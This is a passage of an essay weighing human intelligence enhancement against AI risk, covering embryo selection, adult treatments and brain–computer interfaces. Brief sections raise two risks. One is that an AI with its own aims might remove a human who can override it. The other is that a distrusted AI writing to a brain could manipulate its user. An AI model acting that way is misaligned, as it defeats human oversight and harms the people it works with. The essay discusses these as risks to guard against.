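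People who scored higher on reasoning tests forecast more accurately, but the correlation was only about 0.2. If the relationship were linear and intelligence caused all of it, a gain of 30 IQ points would move an average forecaster past about 65 per cent of the others. How often people updated their forecasts had a correlation with accuracy of around 0.5, though this is partly because later forecasts can draw on more news. A course of about an hour on reasoning about probabilities improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent, and working in teams also helped.

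*Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, and Dan Gardner, describes the top two per cent or so of forecasters. The typical volunteer scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70 per cent of the population, and the typical superforecaster scored higher than about 80 per cent, which is clever but far short of genius. Commitment to improving one's own thinking predicted who became a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence did.

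These figures may understate the value of intelligence. Almost all the volunteers were above average, and a correlation usually looks weaker in a sample that covers only part of the range. Most questions resolved within a year or so, which gave people feedback to learn from. Alignment researchers may get no such feedback before the one case that matters, and nobody knows whether skill at questions with feedback carries over to questions without it.

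### Reasoning that favours one's own side

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would notice when they were rationalising. Psychologists have studied a closely related fault, myside bias, which is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments by whether they suit what one already believes or wants.

Stanovich and West (2007), in *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability*, asked 1,484 university students to rate factual claims that some of them had a reason to dislike, such as claims about the harm of smoking. Smokers and non-smokers rated such claims differently, as did students who differed in sex, drinking habits or religious belief. In eight comparisons, they found very little sign that these gaps were smaller among students with higher cognitive ability, as they should have been if intelligence reduced myside bias.

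In another of their experiments, American students read about a car that was unusually dangerous to other people on the road. About 78 per cent wanted the car banned in the United States when it was German, but only about 51 per cent thought the Germans should ban it when it was American. Students with higher scores on university entrance tests were no more even-handed. Reviewing this work in 2013, Stanovich, West and Toplak concluded that intelligence tests neither measure the ability to avoid myside bias nor serve as a rough guide to it.

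This evidence is the most damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal because it concerns the improvement they are counting on, but it doesn't refute them. The participants were students answering questions quickly with nothing at stake, and a researcher whose mistake could kill everyone has much more reason to be careful. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might also differ from students in ways the samples couldn't reveal. But the data give no reason to expect a higher IQ alone to bring the improvement, so a programme would probably have to select or train people for it separately.

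### Why so few very intelligent people work on AI risk

One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* was discouraged that so few people with IQs above 145, a group they estimated at about 11 million, work on AI risk, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who doesn't. The commenter said these people might never have thought about the danger ten years ago, but no longer have that excuse. They concluded that strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, may depend surprisingly little on intelligence. If so, enhancement wouldn't relieve humanity's main shortage and could create harder strategic problems. A footnote adds that people also took a long time to write down very obvious strategic arguments about AI.

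The count was too high because it assumed that the whole world averages 100. A reply pointed out that test makers set that average using rich, healthy countries. With a world average of 90, the commenter's AI model estimated the number at about one million. A third estimate, which used separate averages for different regions, was 7.5 million, including 6.1 million in East Asia. It assumed an East Asian average of 105, and using slightly lower figures for China reduced the East Asian number to between 4.5 and 5.5 million.

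These estimates are fragile because a small change in the average greatly changes the number of people far above it. Lowering the East Asian average from 105 to 100 would cut the number above 145 by almost two thirds. The estimates may also be too high, according to the reply, because some countries may have tested mainly in their most advantaged cities. However, even one million people is far more than the number working on AI risk, so the argument still holds after these corrections.

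A bigger problem is that the argument doesn't compare very intelligent people with everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 people work on AI risk and 300 of them have IQs above 145. If five million people in the world score that high, about 60 per million of them do this work, compared with about 0.2 per million of everyone else. Very intelligent people would be almost 300 times as likely to do it, even though almost none of them do. The rarity of this work among geniuses would then be weak evidence that intelligence makes no difference. The gap still wouldn't prove that very intelligent people judge better, since research jobs favour people who do well on tests.

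The commenter's practical point holds despite this objection. At the same rate, a million newly enhanced people would add only 60 more workers on AI risk, and many times that number might join AI companies.

Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence belongs with several other rare abilities, including solving deep philosophical problems, organising large groups and understanding how other people see things. Each requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits can achieve much more with a higher IQ. People without them can compensate with intelligence and good ideas learned from others, but only inefficiently. For example, someone with no gift for empathy can still understand others by being very clever and working very hard at it.

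Suppose one person in a thousand has the unknown traits, regardless of IQ. In a population of a million with an average IQ of 100, about 1,350 people score above 145, and only one or two of them have the traits. If everyone gained 30 points, about 160 people would score above 145 and have the traits, which supports his view that enhancement is still worth a great deal. But the number who score above 145 and lack the traits would also rise, from about 1,350 to more than 158,000, and whether the world became safer would depend on what they did with their ability. A small programme of a hundred enhanced researchers, picked for intelligence alone, would probably include nobody with the traits.

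Other explanations don't require poor judgement. *HIA and X-risk part 2* observes that society seldom rewards work whose benefits are distant and go to everyone, such as alignment research or a decision to leave an AI company. People who expect others to act selfishly also have less reason to make sacrifices. A clever engineer can therefore understand the danger and still work at an AI company for the salary. Incentives explain less about people like Tao, who have secure posts and could change subject without losing much. Such people may love their field or doubt they would be useful in another.

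*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a post about making AI systems better at strategy, suggests that strategic skill might be scarce even among clever people because large-scale strategy, like philosophy, provides very little feedback. Someone with a plan for the arrival of AI, for example, may never find out whether it was good. A comment on the post suggests that plenty of people already see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but lack the power to coordinate the world.

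Many able, well-informed people have also studied the arguments and think the risk is small. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debate threats to humanity for several months. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, and the debate barely narrowed the gap. If the superforecasters are right, very intelligent people who work on problems other than AI risk are showing good judgement.

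Their record on AI gives some reason for doubt. In the same tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2 per cent, and experts put it at about 9 per cent. An AI did so in July 2025. One question isn't enough to tell who is right about extinction, but it shows that people with a proven talent for forecasting can be badly wrong about AI, and enhanced people might be too.

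## How much smarter people could be made by genetic and other biological means

The studies of high ability describe people who were born with it, whereas enhancement would have to produce it deliberately. The only genetic method already on sale is embryo selection, for which several American companies rank embryos by predicted intelligence. It might add three to seven IQ points, much less than the 30 to 50 points of strong enhancement. Larger gains would need techniques that researchers have only partly worked out, mostly in animals. The measured effects of enhancement in adults are even smaller than those expected from embryo selection.

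### From gene study to chosen embryo

Embryo selection starts with a genome-wide association study, in which researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each place where genomes commonly differ, they check whether carriers of one version score higher on average than carriers of the other. Thousands of variants affect intelligence, almost all of them only slightly. A polygenic score counts the favourable versions in a genome, weighting each by the strength of its association with test results.

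During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads their DNA, and software calculates each embryo's score. The parents can then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. This process doesn't alter any genes, so the couple could have had the same child without it.

A simple formula gives the expected gain in IQ points over an embryo chosen at random:

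gain = 15 × r × 0.71 × m(n)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The 0.71 is the square root of a half, because the variance of scores among siblings is half that among unrelated people. m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal curve, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54, so a correlation of 0.3 gives 15 × 0.3 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 5 points.

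Doubling the correlation between the genetic score and intelligence doubles the expected gain from embryo selection, but doubling the number of embryos adds much less. The highest score is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean among five embryos, 1.54 among ten, 2.51 among a hundred and 3.24 among a thousand, so selecting from a thousand embryos would only about double the gain from selecting from ten.

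### Estimates from 2014 to 2026

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years. They estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. This estimate assumed a score that captured all the genetic influence on intelligence, so it was a forecast of what selection might one day achieve. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, considered only the common variants that association studies usually measure and gave an upper limit of 9 points.

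In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested a polygenic score feasible at the time, which explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. They paired the genomes of 919 Greek men at random, simulated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs, and compared the highest-scoring embryo with the average. The mean gain was about 3 IQ points, or about 2.5 with the five embryos that a typical IVF cycle yields.

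They also looked at real children, using height because they had better data on it. In 28 large families with adult children, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven, and in five families that child was shorter than the siblings' average. The height score explained about 24 per cent of the variance in height, more than companies now claim for their intelligence scores, so parents who choose an embryo for IQ today should expect to be disappointed at least as often.

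Scores have improved since 2019, but a score can look better than it is because, among unrelated people, it may partly pick up variants that are common in well-off families, whose children do well for other reasons. That doesn't help rank embryos with the same parents, so *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, stresses that companies have to test their scores on siblings.

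Herasight screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity as well as disease (Stein 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a study by the company's researchers, found a correlation of 0.41 between the predictor and scores on a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, the effect was only slightly smaller, at 0.36, which implies a gain of 5.8 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. The test had only 13 questions, so its scores contain a lot of random error. After correcting for that error and adding a smaller American sample, the researchers put the figure at 0.45, which implies a gain of 7.3 points.

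The geneticist Sasha Gusev is much less enthusiastic. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he takes 14 per cent of the variance as the most that any such score could explain within families. On that assumption, his simulation gives a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos, and he points out that one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. His ceiling is almost the same as Herasight's uncorrected result, so they disagree mainly about the correction and about whether such gains are worth having. The correction is reasonable in principle, because genes affect a person's ability and not the noise in a short test, but it depends on a good estimate of that noise.

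Herasight keeps secret how it builds the score, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Its researchers acknowledge that Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), at King's College London, found a larger drop within families in other data.

In September 2026 a competitor, Nucleus Genomics, advertised a gain of 14 points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who don't screen would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain is about 7 points. The formula also gives 7 points if, as the company says, its score explains about 19 per cent of the variance between siblings after correction. A week before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could tell which embryo would be the smartest, and the company said it would appeal.

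| Score | Variance explained | Gain from ten embryos (IQ points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All genetic influence, assumed in 2014 | about 50% | 11.5 |
| Upper limit for common variants | 33% | 9 |
| Score available in 2019 | 4% | 3 |
| Sceptic's ceiling from sibling data | 14% | 6 |
| Herasight, uncorrected (company study) | 13% | 5.8 |
| Herasight, corrected for test error (company study) | 20% | 7.3 |
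| Nucleus, corrected for test error (company claim) | 19% | 7 |

### Why real gains are smaller

Few couples have ten good embryos. Karavani and colleagues report that about 35 per cent of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60 per cent when she is 40. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to implant, and then the parents have to use the next-best one.

Parents may also want to select for other traits, and giving equal weight to four unrelated traits halves the gain in each compared with selecting for it alone. Couples with similar abilities may have embryos that differ less than the formula assumes. Scores are less accurate for people whose ancestry is rare in the original studies. In Herasight's study, the correlation among African American children was 64 per cent as large as among children of European descent, which would cut a gain of 7.3 points to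 4.7.

Even in good conditions, chance and upbringing affect a child's IQ more than embryo selection does. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which choosing among ten embryos raises the expected IQ of an average couple's child to 106. The child would still have about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 100.

A gain of this size matters more across a population. Of 100,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 135 will score above 145. If selection raised the average to 107, about 565 would. But each of the 100,000 couples would need IVF and ten healthy embryos. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that one customer paid Nucleus about $10,000 for embryo screening alone.

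### What strong enhancement would need

Choosing the embryo with the highest polygenic score out of ten raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calculates that a gain of 50 IQ points would take an increase of about ten standard deviations. He assumes that each standard deviation of score adds a third of a standard deviation of IQ, which is close to what Herasight measured in siblings. He wants there to be many people seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally, and a 50-point gain would take an average couple's child less than halfway there.

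One way to select this strongly is iterated embryo selection, which EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* defines as repeated cycles of sequencing and selecting embryos in the laboratory. Technicians would take stem cells from the best embryo, grow them into eggs or sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from another selected embryo, and select again. A generation would take months instead of decades. If each round added 6 points, five rounds would add 30, but later rounds would probably add less because selection uses up useful variation. The laboratory would also need many unrelated donors at the start to avoid inbreeding.

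Chromosome selection would instead build a genome by taking, from each parent, the higher-scoring copy of each chromosome pair. A natural embryo would get all 46 of the better copies about once in 70 trillion times. If all chromosomes mattered equally, selecting all 46 would raise the score by about 3.8 standard deviations, or about 20 IQ points at Herasight's uncorrected figure. Strong enhancement would therefore need chromosomes from more than two people, or another method as well.

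The third way is to edit many genes at once. Suppose each edit adds a fifth of a point, so that 30 points takes 150 edits. Every edit would have to change a variant that affects the brain. Selection is easier because it can use a marker that has no effect, as long as the marker is usually inherited with a variant that does. Editing the marker would do nothing, so if half the targets were only markers, the embryo would need 300 edits, each with some risk of damaging DNA.

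Growing eggs or sperm from ordinary cells has worked in mice. In 2016 a Japanese team turned reprogrammed mouse cells into eggs entirely in a dish, and some of the fertilised eggs became healthy pups. In 2018 Japanese researchers grew human cells that resembled an early stage of egg development. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard about half their chromosomes. Around 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for about six days, but their chromosomes were abnormal. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so the method wouldn't provide the large supply that repeated selection needs. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, the company Conception is trying to make human eggs from blood cells.

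Benson-Tilsen thinks that making a cell with the desired genome is probably not very hard, and that the main bottleneck is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes the cell uses. Natural eggs and sperm carry particular patterns of these marks, and an embryo without them may not develop properly even if all its genes are right. He hopes to avoid part of the problem by using chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm, which already carry the correct marks.

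Gene editing in pigs is a partial precedent for editing on the necessary scale. In 2023 the company eGenesis reported pigs with 69 edits, designed to make their kidneys safer for human patients. But 59 of those edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so the same molecular guides could find them all. Raising intelligence would require different changes at hundreds of separate sites. In humans, the scientist He Jiankui tried to alter a single gene related to HIV infection in embryos that became twin girls, born in 2018. He didn't produce the exact change he intended, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

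### What the law allows

Choosing embryos by intelligence is legal in the United States, where no federal law restricts the traits that parents may select for. Karavani and colleagues found in 2019 that much of Europe allowed embryo testing only for a high risk of serious disease, Britain had a list of approved conditions, and Israel and China did not allow selection for traits. Freedom Bunker reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that screening embryos with polygenic scores was unproven and that clinics should not yet offer it. According to a 2026 opinion article in Live Science, there is no agreed standard of accuracy, and companies face few consequences for misleading advertising.

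The methods that might give strong enhancement face much stricter rules. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of embryo editing. British law rules out both editing and laboratory-grown eggs, because it allows fertility treatment only with eggs and sperm that came from a person's ovaries or testes and have unaltered nuclear DNA.

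### Drugs, stimulation and gene therapy for adults

Treatments for adults would avoid the 20-year wait, but the effects measured so far are small. In 2020, the psychologist Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials of stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tests by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, those gains would be about 3 and 2 points. The trials measured performance on specific tasks, such as remembering a list, while the drug was active, so they don't show a lasting rise in general intelligence.

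Stimulants may not help at all with harder problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people stimulants or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. People on the drugs tried harder but made worse choices. This task resembles research more closely than a memory test does, because there are too many combinations to check one by one.

Brain stimulation has a similar record. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of weak electric current applied through the scalp and found that a single session had no reliable effect on thinking or memory. Benson-Tilsen suspects that magnetic stimulation could at best remove something that holds a person back, but not raise the limit of what that person can understand.

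Changing genes in an adult's brain might do more in theory. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would count as strong enhancement. No experiment supports that figure, and he calls the numbers in his summary table made up. Like Shulman, he expects editing to help less once the brain has developed. The editing tools would also have to reach billions of cells without harming them. In 2024 American regulators approved a gene therapy that surgeons deliver directly into the brain, but it adds a working copy of one gene to one small region, in patients with a severe inherited disease.

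He also considers transplanting more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons. Surgeons have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage, but nobody yet knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality or make so many of them integrate usefully. Another idea is to use signalling molecules to restore childlike learning in adults, but he hasn't investigated it enough to say whether it makes sense.

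### Whether adult methods would be faster

Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics would be almost useless for influencing AI if AGI arrived within 15 years. He still doubts that switching to methods for enhancing adults would produce strong enhancement sooner, unless a government funded a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

His main reason is that reprogenetics can draw on data that already exist, because every living person is a natural experiment in how genes affect intelligence. Someone who tries a new treatment on an adult may wait a year for one result. Repeated tests are also hard to interpret, because people improve with practice. A real gain might take years to show, since a person with a better brain would still have to develop better ways of thinking. Animal tests can help establish safety but not the effect on human intelligence.

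Money is another reason, because the technology for choosing a child's intelligence is mostly the same as the technology for avoiding inherited disease. Parents, doctors and investors therefore have reasons unrelated to AI to develop it, while adult enhancement has no comparable market. He expects that inventing a method for adults would require many slow experiments in sequence, which could easily take longer than the 20 years a child needs to grow up.

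This is a good argument against expecting a quick adult method, but reprogenetics would be slow too. Strong reprogenetics still needs laboratory work, then safety studies and changes in the law, before the 20 years begin. Benson-Tilsen has concentrated on reprogenetics himself and says he could easily be wrong about adult methods. A successful adult treatment would also spread sooner, because its first users could already be trained researchers.

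### Extremes and side effects

All these forecasts of large gains assume that the effects of variants add up. That is a good approximation for differences between ordinary people, but a genome ten standard deviations above average would contain a combination of favourable variants that nobody has ever carried. A commenter on one of Benson-Tilsen's essays argued that small genetic effects measured in ordinary people may not hold far outside the usual range, whereas engineers could rely on the laws of motion when they first sent a rocket to the Moon.

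Selection in farm animals can take a trait far beyond its original range. A 2005 meat chicken weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a breed from the 1950s. But fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems, and Karavani and colleagues also cite serious health problems in dairy cattle. Breeders could weigh their chickens and discard the lines that did badly, whereas a programme for human intelligence would have to predict problems in advance.

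Some side effects may come from the variants themselves. Karavani and colleagues note that variants associated with higher IQ also tend to be associated with autism and anorexia, though with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. Herasight's researchers found no increase in autistic symptoms among American children with higher scores. They also linked higher scores to better self-reported health and less heart and metabolic disease. These results come from people within the natural range, so they are reassuring about a gain of 7 points but provide little evidence about a gain of 50.

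Gusev describes a large analysis in which the effects of genetic variants on a child's own intelligence had a correlation of about -0.6 with the effects on the child of the same variants in the parents, whether or not the child inherited them. He doubts that genes work in opposite directions in parents and children, and suspects hidden errors in the data. Such errors would slightly reduce the gains from ordinary embryo selection, but they could cause harm if selection were pushed to ten standard deviations.

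Benson-Tilsen would limit the risk by stopping at a chosen level and by selecting for health and mental stability at the same time. That is sensible, but a score can only protect against problems that researchers have already measured. The oldest children born after polygenic screening were a little over five in 2025, according to City News Service. Schizophrenia usually appears in early adulthood and dementia after 65, so doctors couldn't rule out a higher risk of either until decades after the first strongly enhanced children were born. To produce a large group of enhanced researchers before then, parents would have to accept those risks without the evidence.

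## Brain–computer interfaces and human–AI teams: can people keep pace?

People who want humans to keep pace with AI often put their hopes in brain–computer interfaces, because an interface could in principle help an adult within months of surgery, and the user could connect it to a better AI system every year. Strong biological enhancement would probably come through children, who need about twenty years to grow up.

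### The case for merging

An article in The Conversation criticises Musk's proposed merger but also explains the idea behind it. With a good enough interface, people could use machine learning to extend their own abilities, and could compensate for its weaknesses, such as in judgements that depend on context. Musk still expects rapid progress. In October 2026, he predicted that the output of implants made by his company Neuralink would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

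Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* reports that the neuroscientist Christof Koch called for a "crash program" to develop safe, cheap implants. Beyond any gain in speed, he thought they might let people acquire skills and facts without trying, or even join two brains into one conscious mind.

In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Trent McConaghy argues for developing interfaces as fast as possible. He thinks nobody can slow AI down or keep a superintelligence confined, so people need hardware that can compete with it. A silicon "co-brain" could offer at least a hundred times the storage and computing power of a biological brain, but the slow connection between them would leave most of that capacity unused. He expects people to start with devices such as glasses that display silent messages, then accept implants because they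 want more speed and fear being overtaken. As the connection improved, the silicon would do more and more of the thinking, until the biological part was no longer needed. McConaghy says the person would still be the same, in the way that a bicycle becomes part of its rider.

The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that an AI, unlike a bicycle, can have its own aims. If the AI does 99 per cent of the thinking, the pair will pursue the person's aims only if someone has already aligned the AI, and a faster connection doesn't align it.

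### What a merger would consist of

Advocates of merging with AI seldom say what it would involve in practice. In the LessWrong post *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav looked for a clear account, found none, and worked through some possibilities.

A person with a brain implant could supply the AI's values. The AI would describe possible outcomes, the implant would read how desirable each one seemed to her, and the AI would work towards those she found most desirable. Reading her values directly, rather than her reactions to outcomes, would be more ambitious, but the brain probably doesn't store basic values separately from habits and intermediate goals.

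A person with a brain implant could also do some of an AI's thinking. If long-term planning is the part of the AI most likely to go wrong, developers could give her that job and leave short-term tasks to the machine. She could instead follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and object when it looked suspicious. She might also be able to override its actions directly, though an AI with different aims would then have a reason to remove her.

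niplav's main objection is that a person at a keyboard can already do nearly all of this, only more slowly. An interface would therefore multiply her speed by some constant without giving her a new way to make an AI safe. An improving AI would soon cancel that gain, as in Shulman's estimate of "weeks or months".

niplav also shares Shulman's worry about letting a distrusted AI write to a brain. People have long experience of others trying to manipulate them through speech, but nothing has prepared the brain for an attack on its neurons. An implant that only reads brain activity avoids this danger, and the implants in the trials described below are of that kind. The implant Koch wanted, which would put knowledge into the brain, would have to write as well.

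After collecting the arguments, niplav valued research on brain–computer interfaces about 1.5 times as much as before, partly because better recordings from living brains could help neuroscience. But niplav still rated other alignment work higher, and worried that a company had been founded on a plan that nobody had written down.

### The bandwidth dispute

On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already move text from the internet into the brain, and that the visual system takes in written words very well. To do better than reading, an implant would have to connect each new fact or skill to what the person already believes and can do, and nobody knows how the brain stores those things. They add that AI researchers might use a partial understanding of how the brain stores knowledge before biologists could complete it.

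Koch himself has given reasons to expect slow progress. He told John Horgan, the journalist who wrote the Scientific American article, that the neural code is almost certainly not as simple or universal as the genetic code. The brain seems to encode sounds differently from smells, for example, and it may develop new codes as needed. A method for writing one kind of information into the brain might therefore be no help with another.

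Output from the brain is closer to practical, but it may not be what limits people's speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or memorising cards. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. People's senses collect vastly more, but very little of it affects their decisions. Since the rate is about as low in memory contests as in typing, slow fingers can't be the whole explanation. If Zheng and Meister are right, most of the capacity of a faster connection out of the brain would go unused.

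The estimate comes from tasks that people do deliberately, one thing at a time. An implant might instead use the brain's faster, unconscious processing, such as the kind that recognises faces, but no trial has shown this.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a perfect interface would be enough. They argue that if a person could download experiences and control ten computers by thought, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. This argument is decisive if people must match AI's speed, but it matters less if they only need to understand a few important choices.

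### How one slow member limits a team

If a tenth of a human–AI team's work has to pass through a person working at normal speed, the team can never work more than ten times as fast as that person alone, even if the AI finishes everything else instantly. A brain–computer interface that doubled the person's speed would raise the limit to twenty times their original speed, but a system that didn't need the person would not have this limit.

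Computer designers use the same rule, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component will help. The team's speed is

speed = 1 / (h/k + (1 − h)/a)

where h is the share of the work that passes through the person, k is how many times faster the interface makes her, and a is how many times faster than an ordinary person the AI is. With h at a tenth, the formula gives these speeds:

| Speed of the AI | Team with an ordinary person | Team with a person twice as fast | Team with a person ten times as fast | AI alone |
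|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 17 | 53 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 20 | 92 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the AI can do the person's share of the work as well as she can. As long as it can't, removing her makes the work faster but worse, so employers have a reason to keep her.

The table also overstates how much interfaces help, because an interface speeds up communication but not thinking. Suppose the person spends a fifth of her time reading and typing and the rest thinking. An interface that made communication instantaneous would raise the limit from 10 to only 12.5. If she spent half her time reading and typing, the limit would rise to 20.

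A human–AI team could go much faster by giving its human member less to do. Cutting her share of the work from a tenth to a hundredth raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, without surgery. But she would then see only a hundredth of the work, and her influence would depend on whether that part included the important decisions. Competition would push firms to keep reducing her share as long as speed was more profitable than supervision.

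Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, reaches a similar limit by a different argument. He assumes that a decision is a person's own only if her brain does the processing that settles it. Added machinery then lets her process any amount of information, but her capacity for real consent can't exceed what her brain can exchange with the machine. An AI that improves exponentially will eventually pass that limit.

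McConaghy believes the silicon is "still you". Kitamura assumes the opposite, and the model doesn't settle which of them is right. It does show that McConaghy needs to establish that the machine's part of a decision expresses the person's will. Kitamura also proposes adding laboratory-grown brain tissue, arguing that living tissue could extend her capacity to consent without limit. He offers no experimental evidence for this and accepts that a larger addition would be more likely to change who she is.

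### What implants have achieved

Implant trials so far have tried to restore abilities lost to paralysis or disease. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the part of the brain that controls movement, and software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movements. A participant can then move a cursor by trying to move a paralyzed hand.

Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and no health authority had approved its device for general use. The implant has 1,024 electrodes on thin threads, some of which pulled out of the first participant's brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that he could still control a cursor with only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes working. Neuralink says it has since changed its procedure and obtained better signals in most later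 participants.

CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that one participant controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits a second in 2026, Neuralink's best result. On a grid of about a thousand squares, one correct choice carries about ten bits, so this is a little more than one correct choice a second. Neuralink estimates that an able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits a second, and concludes that its record is higher than most people's rate. CHIP.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, and that the figures come from the company.

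Speech implants are harder to compare with ordinary ability, because most systems also use a language model to correct the output. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease who used 256 electrodes to talk at about 32 words a minute. Neuralink has since announced a faster result from one participant's first week. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, describes this as an early figure that may not hold for other users. In a separate trial by the BrainGate group, two people typed by attempting finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that they used the system at home and needed as few as 30 practice sentences.

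| Implant | People tested | Fastest result | Error rate | Length of use |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Neuralink, cursor | 6 set personal records | 11.32 bits a second | Included in the score | Over 50,000 hours among all participants |
| Neuralink, speech | 1 | 75 words a minute | 5.8% | First week |
| UC Davis, speech | 1 | About 32 words a minute | 2.5% | 248 hours over eight months |
| BrainGate, typing | 2 | 22 words a minute | 1.6% | Used at home |

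These are very large gains for someone who can't move or speak, but most of the implants perform below a healthy person's ordinary ability. People usually talk at around 150 words a minute, twice as fast as the best result in the table, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's own goal as 140. Only the cursor record exceeds ordinary ability, by 13 to 42 per cent on the company's figures, and controlling a cursor faster wouldn't make the user think any better.

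Interface speeds have risen steadily but not explosively. The best published rate has roughly tripled in nine years, from 3.7 bits a second in a 2017 Stanford trial. After Neuralink's second operation in 2024, Musk predicted that the company would beat the existing record by orders of magnitude within years. Reaching even 100 bits a second would take a ninefold increase from the best published rate.

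The practicality of implants has improved faster than their speed. The first Neuralink participant had recorded more than 9,000 hours by October 2026, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. That is around nine hours a day since his operation. Participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating the software because the recorded signals drift. With software trained on the accumulated recordings, some now need ten minutes a week, and in one test a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

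Hardware may soon carry far more information than any user has sent. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims over 200 bits a second for the company's implant. Paradromics measured this in sheep by playing sequences of tones and decoding them from the part of the brain that processes sound. The result shows how much the device can transmit, but Zheng and Meister's estimate leaves doubt about whether a person could deliberately produce 200 bits a second.

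A recent Neuralink prototype suggests how people may use these devices. A participant who couldn't move or speak gave a silent command of only a few words, and Grok, an AI system from another of Musk's companies, took control of his computer and carried it out. As AI agents do more of each task, users need to send less information, so a very fast connection becomes less useful.

### Teams of people and AI systems

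If a brain–computer interface let someone work more closely with an AI, she would still have to know when to trust the AI. Experiments on people who use AI through ordinary screens show that this is difficult.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, human–AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

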